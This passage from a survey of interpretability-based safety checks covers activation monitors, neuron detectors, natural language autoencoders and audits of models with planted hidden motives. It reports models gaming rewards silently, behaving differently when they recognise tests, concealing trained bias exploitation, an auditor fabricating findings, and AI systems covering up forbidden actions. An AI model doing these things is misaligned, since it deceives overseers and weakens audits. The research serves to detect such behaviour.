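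Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that fitted 4,332 training images. However, the rule applies to a layer of ten units, which are apparently the network's final scores for the ten digits rather than hidden neurons. It requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to be below limits of 889 to 1,778, which is nearly the same as requiring 5 to have the highest score.

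A rule for the digit 2 used hidden neurons in the layer before and was much harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou showed that no image within the ranges could fit the rule and be classified as any digit from 4 to 9, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. When a proof fails, Prophecy narrows the neurons' ranges to the values from one training image, and then does the same with the pixels. The last attempt always succeeds, because it covers a single image that the network has already classified. A proved rule may therefore cover only one image, so readers need the ranges to judge how much Prophecy has proved.

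The team also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model, but tested them only on data. One rule predicted when CLIP would misclassify a picture of a car or truck. Its precision was 100% on the images used to find it and 36% on new ones.

### Proofs about language models

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers, without MLPs, that pick the largest of several numbers. A better understanding of a model made the proofs shorter. The main obstacle was the small errors left over in each part of the explanation. Each error has to be counted at its worst possible value in a proof, and the total quickly becomes too large for the result to be useful.

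In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a GPT-2-sized model so that its choice between a single and a double closing quotation mark could be proved correct. Somani removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced attention heads with short programs and retuned only the parts that use the programs' outputs. The final circuit has three connections, and a solver proved that it chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

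Simply running the 1,280 prompts would have established that much. The solver was needed for a second result, that small changes to the final residual stream can't alter the choice. For each prompt,

safe change = lead of the right mark / sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights

The smallest safe change was 0.015 per coordinate, so any smaller change leaves all 1,280 answers the same. Both results apply to the rebuilt model, not to the one Somani started from. The solver also found a counterexample outside the list. On a similar task with square and curly brackets, no circuit was exact until it included all 144 attention heads.

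In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated a limit on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can depart from the models they describe when words are replaced with synonyms. Their solver can't yet track these changes through a whole language model, so they checked each layer separately, using a region built from residual streams observed there. In GPT-2, the guaranteed limit on the error was much looser in later layers.

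Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with the solver in mind tightened the limit by about 90%. Even so, the solver could confirm only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features as certain to stay among the strongest after the swaps. Ladner and Althoff attribute much of this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when they replaced one word. A rule that uses such features as predicates could therefore stop applying to a sentence after a change a reader would hardly notice.

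## What can safety checks built on neurons and rules detect?

Developers use information from inside a model for two kinds of safety check, monitoring and auditing. Monitoring means reading the model's activations while people use it and raising an alarm when the activations match something harmful. A monitor has to use little enough compute to run on every conversation, and it must raise very few false alarms. Auditing means examining a model, usually before release, for behaviour that ordinary tests have missed. An auditor can spend hours on one model but often doesn't know what to look for.

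### Monitoring with rules

Most monitors that read activations are classifiers trained on broad collections of misuse. *GAVEL* criticises them as imprecise, inflexible and hard to interpret. It proposes detecting small "cognitive elements" in the activations, such as "making a threat" or payment processing, and writing rules that combine them. Each element is a predicate in the sense used so far.

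Suppose a company wants to catch extortion, which occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that threats and payments are unrelated in all the other conversations:

| Alarm rule | Extortion caught | Other conversations flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9 of 10 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| Payment | 9 of 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Threat and payment | 8 of 10 | 100 | 7% |

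Requiring both a threat and a payment misses one more case but removes at least 95% of the false alarms. The gain is smaller if the two often occur together in harmless text, such as debt collection letters ("pay by Friday or we will go to court") and ransom demands in crime novels. If half of the harmless conversations with a threat also involved a payment, the combined rule would flag 1,000 of them, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The company would then need a further condition, such as an exception for fiction.

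*GAVEL* borrows the idea of shared rules from cybersecurity, where teams use them to recognise attacks. A company can change a rule without retraining the model or the detectors, and a reviewer can see which elements set off an alarm. The paper reports that combining elements improves precision.

The reviewer still depends on the elements being named accurately. A detector called "making a threat" might respond to angry language in general, much as the invented filter labelled "bed" responded to pillows, and the reviewer could not tell this from reading the rule. A rule also covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has thought to describe.

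### Labelled features for dangerous topics

A monitor could also take its predicates from a catalogue of labelled features. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, built one for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with 1,758 sparse-autoencoder features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. The 2025 version reported 2,059 such features, which it called "neurons".

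Labelling every feature would have cost too much, so the team first looked for the relevant ones:

1. Collect queries about a risky topic. Have a language model rewrite each one without the risky concept, changing as little else as possible.
2. Record which features are active on the original query and which are active on the rewritten one.
3. Keep the features that are active on enough of the originals and on few of the rewritten copies.
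4. Have a language model write a label for each remaining feature from examples at several levels of activation.
5. Score each label by simulation, with a model predicting which segments of new queries activate the feature.

Predicting segments instead of single tokens made the last step 55% cheaper, but the test is coarser. If a feature is active in the first, third and fourth of four segments and the model predicts only the first and third, the correlation is about 0.6.

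The rewritten queries are good near misses, but half of the test queries are risky, a far higher share than in ordinary use. A feature that is active on 30 of 100 originals and 3 of 100 rewritten copies has a test precision of 0.91. If 1 in 1,000 real queries were risky and the error rates stayed the same, only 1% of the feature's flags would be correct. Its real precision could be higher, because most ordinary queries resemble the risky ones less than the rewritten copies do.

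The team also compared autoencoders that allow different numbers of features to be active at once. These are the results for the MLP output of one middle layer:

| Active features per token | Rise in the model's loss | Safety features found | Average label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.124 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.069 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 264 | 0.38 |
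| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0 | – |

The autoencoder that reconstructed the layer most accurately had no usable safety features, so a team choosing by reconstruction error alone would have picked the worst one for safety checks. Weng and colleagues suggest that risky topics take up only a small part of what the model represents, and that an autoencoder with many active features uses fewer of them to represent that part.

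The label scores are low and depend heavily on the model that writes the labels. DeepSeek-R1's labels averaged 0.33, and those of QwQ-32B, a smaller model, averaged 0.19. A catalogue with such scores can help a researcher find features worth examining, but each label would need its own test before anyone used it to block a conversation.

### Neurons as detectors

Shone and Dunlap tried to detect harmful text using the neurons of open-weight models, without training an autoencoder or collecting labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and the words that the J-lens found in their output vectors.

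The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, which looks for listed words, and similarity search, which looks for text with a similar meaning. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are most useful for a new kind of misuse, when a developer can describe the problem but has too few examples to train a good classifier.

The result is also a practical test of the neuron labels. If the labels had been badly wrong, a program that relied on them would have selected poor detectors. The result doesn't show that each neuron's label is complete.

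The team also steered the models' behaviour by adding the chosen neurons' output vectors to the residual stream, which worked about as well as trained steering methods. This shows the effect of adding the vectors, but not whether the neurons cause the same behaviour when the models run normally.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the monitor that needs the least compute would read only the router's log. It could detect harmful prompts if they always went to the same few experts, but a 2026 study of Mixtral's routing on harmful prompts found no fixed set of safety experts. This finding is compatible with the earlier result that ablating a few experts can switch refusals on and off, since those experts may also process many harmless requests.

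### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors have an advantage if they can compare a model with the version from which its developer trained it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. They used "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Theirs had one of three problems:

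- a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger
- emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with that trait

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and the team also built methods that find them from the weights. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from the original training. If this holds generally, labels written for the original model would stay useful after fine-tuning, and an auditor could read the list of changed neurons as a rough description of what the model had learned. The method needs the original model, which outside auditors may not have access to.

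Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Researchers usually measure its success by how much the model's accuracy falls on a set of questions, in this case cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark. A model can get the same low score whether it has lost the facts or still has them but is prevented from using them.

Most of the tested methods appeared to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The methods whose effect carried over to new questions used a mechanism that resembled a backdoor, which suggests that the topic itself triggers wrong answers. An auditor who looked only at the test scores would have concluded that these models lacked the knowledge.

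### Turning activations into sentences

Another approach skips labels for single units and describes a whole internal state at once. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to do this. They use "activation" for the complete residual-stream vector at one layer and token, not for the output of a neuron. The procedure is:

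1. Take a vector from the model under study.
2. Give it to the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of a word in its prompt. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only these paragraphs to the second copy, the reconstructor, which tries to produce the original vector.
4. Train both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

The measure of success is the *R*² from the OthelloGPT study, applied to whole vectors. The copies first learned from another model's summaries of text, which brought *R*² to 0.3–0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

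This training doesn't reward the text for being true or even readable. The two copies could have developed a private code, so the team paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their paragraphs. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. The explanations often contain false claims about the text the model has read, and more training didn't make these rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A reader can check such claims against the text, but there is no similar check for claims about the model's reasoning, which is usually what an auditor wants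 to know about.

The team therefore looked for independent evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. The model still answered in Russian after the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations led the team to suspect that someone had translated some training questions into English but left the answers in the original language, and the team later found such data. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone, because the team could have searched the training data and found no such examples.

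They also tested an explanation by intervening on the model. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although the reward did appear in the explanations. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the reconstructor to convert both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between these vectors to the model's residual stream produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. However, the model's behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

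### Does the model represent the situation as a test?

An audit can also go wrong if the model behaves better when its input looks like a test. Some models say in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, but a model could represent this suspicion internally without writing it down. To look for this, Fraser-Taliente's team chose 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts, generated an explanation for each token, and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test.

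Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives these rates:

| Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Coding problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified | 26% |
| Tests of destructive actions during coding | 16% |
| Real use of Claude by people who had agreed to share their data | Less than 1% |

In the tests of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

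The researchers could not directly observe whether the model "believed" it was in a test, so they checked whether the measured rate of this belief changed when it should. Steering the model towards its internal representation of a test raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. When Claude rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

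These checks support comparisons between sets of transcripts, but the percentages depend on the procedure. If each of a transcript's 50 explanations had an independent 0.1% chance of a false mention, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Random sampling can also miss real mentions. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the model wrote openly about being in a test more often than the explanations mentioned it, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a long answer.

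The method takes too much computation to use as a constant monitor. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. A small classifier that reads the same vector needs only a little arithmetic for each token.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

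Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a behaviour in a model and counting how often auditors find it. Fraser-Taliente's team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about an academic paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases without admitting it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the invented paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it.

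The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier study that introduced the audited model. The agent could question the model and, depending on the experiment, use several other tools. It succeeded only if its report showed that the model had knowledge of these biases as a documented phenomenon, so finding the chocolate wasn't enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions that two researchers had adjusted on 22 reports they had graded by hand.

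Anthropic reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% without them. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for single biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Natural language autoencoders helped the agent connect the biases, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found.

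Unexpectedly, the agent did worse when it could search more of the training data. When it could search only the data from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, and the explanations gave no benefit. When it could search all the data, it spent most of its time on the later stages, and natural language autoencoders improved its success rate.

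Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier than a real audit. The team trained the autoencoders on a layer where an earlier study had already found a representation of reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had learned from the same invented documents, and some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the vector it was describing. The team interprets the result as drawing out this latent knowledge.

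Other auditors rely mainly on conversation. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose hidden behaviour came from instructions at the start of the conversation. They first rewarded the auditor for alarming findings, and it learned to manufacture them. They then rewarded it for naming the planted behaviour, and it learned to state conclusions its investigation hadn't established.

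In the version that worked best, a judge compared two investigations of the same model. Half of the training cases had no planted behaviour, which taught the auditor not to raise false alarms. The auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%. Its most common strategy was to vary the wording and the situation systematically instead of pressing the model to admit to a planted behaviour.

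Researchers can also use planted behaviours to show that existing audits are weak. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, includes models that fine-tuning has made harder to audit. According to Rosu and Wang, it showed that the auditing systems in use largely fail against such models. Rosu and Wang's own auditor transferred to AuditBench's fine-tuned models, although it was trained only on behaviours planted through instructions.

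### What a clean report is worth

The main limit of every audit is that failing to find a problem doesn't show that there isn't one. The auditor may have asked the wrong questions, read the wrong layer or used a tool that can't detect the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, for instance, that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. A formal proof could rule out a behaviour completely, but nobody can yet prove anything so broad for large language models.

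Tests with planted behaviours partly answer this question by showing how often an audit misses a behaviour known to be present. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and an audit finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The audit identifies 15 models and gives the other 985 a clean report. Of those 985, 85 still have the motive, so a clean report lowers the probability of a hidden motive only from 10% to 8.6%.

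Repeating the audit ten times would reduce the remaining risk to about 2% if the attempts were independent, because all ten would miss the motive about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). But ten runs of the same auditor with the same tools are likely to miss the same things, so the real risk would be higher. Runs that use different methods are less likely to overlap in what they miss.

The measured rate of 12–15% also applies only to problems like the planted ones. It comes from repeated attempts on a single model with a single motive, so another motive could be much easier or harder to find. A larger collection of planted behaviours would give a better estimate, but an audit that found 20 out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. A behaviour that arises by accident in training may also leave different traces from one that researchers planted. Anthropic calls its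 own test a "toy model" and treats the results with caution.

Audits of known problems help with this last point. The Russian answers were a real fault whose cause the team could confirm, and developers might use unlearning in practice. There are too few such cases to estimate a miss rate, but they show that the tools can work on problems nobody planted.

### Practical use or full understanding?

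The two best-known industrial teams in the field have shifted their efforts towards checks like these. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team was moving away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. They want researchers to measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests whose results would change a researcher's mind about whether a method is useful.

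Their main cautionary example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of 2024 on. They measured progress largely by how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. They now say it was unclear what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant. They learned more from testing specific predictions, such as that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. That prediction was mostly wrong. The results of Weng's team support the criticism of reconstruction error, since the autoencoder that rebuilt activations most accurately had no usable safety features.

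Nanda and colleagues cite an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by a team at Anthropic as a good example of practical work. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests. When the team subtracted a vector that represented being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team found this using a vector and a test of whether subtracting it changed the model's behaviour, without a full account of how the model works.

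Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are to monitor misaligned reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's written output and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models reason and generalise.

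Lindsey gives two reasons that concern monitoring and auditing. First, written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what a model does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what led to such behaviour.

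Neither team has declared full reverse-engineering impossible. Nanda and colleagues say it may work with more time and that other researchers need not stop. But they argue that it still looks far off, while partial understanding has already proved useful. One commenter on their post objected that researchers who choose projects for benefits they can foresee are less likely to make fundamental discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

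Cammarata is more optimistic about full understanding, concluding that researchers can study neurons directly without first untangling them. If that is right, some of the difficulties that led the two teams to change course came from the tools rather than the networks. Shone and Dunlap's experiments give this view some practical support, but trained classifiers still usually detected harmful text better than their neurons did. A better test would be an audit that compares how well neurons, natural language autoencoders and conversation alone reveal the same planted behaviours, with the same auditor and budget.
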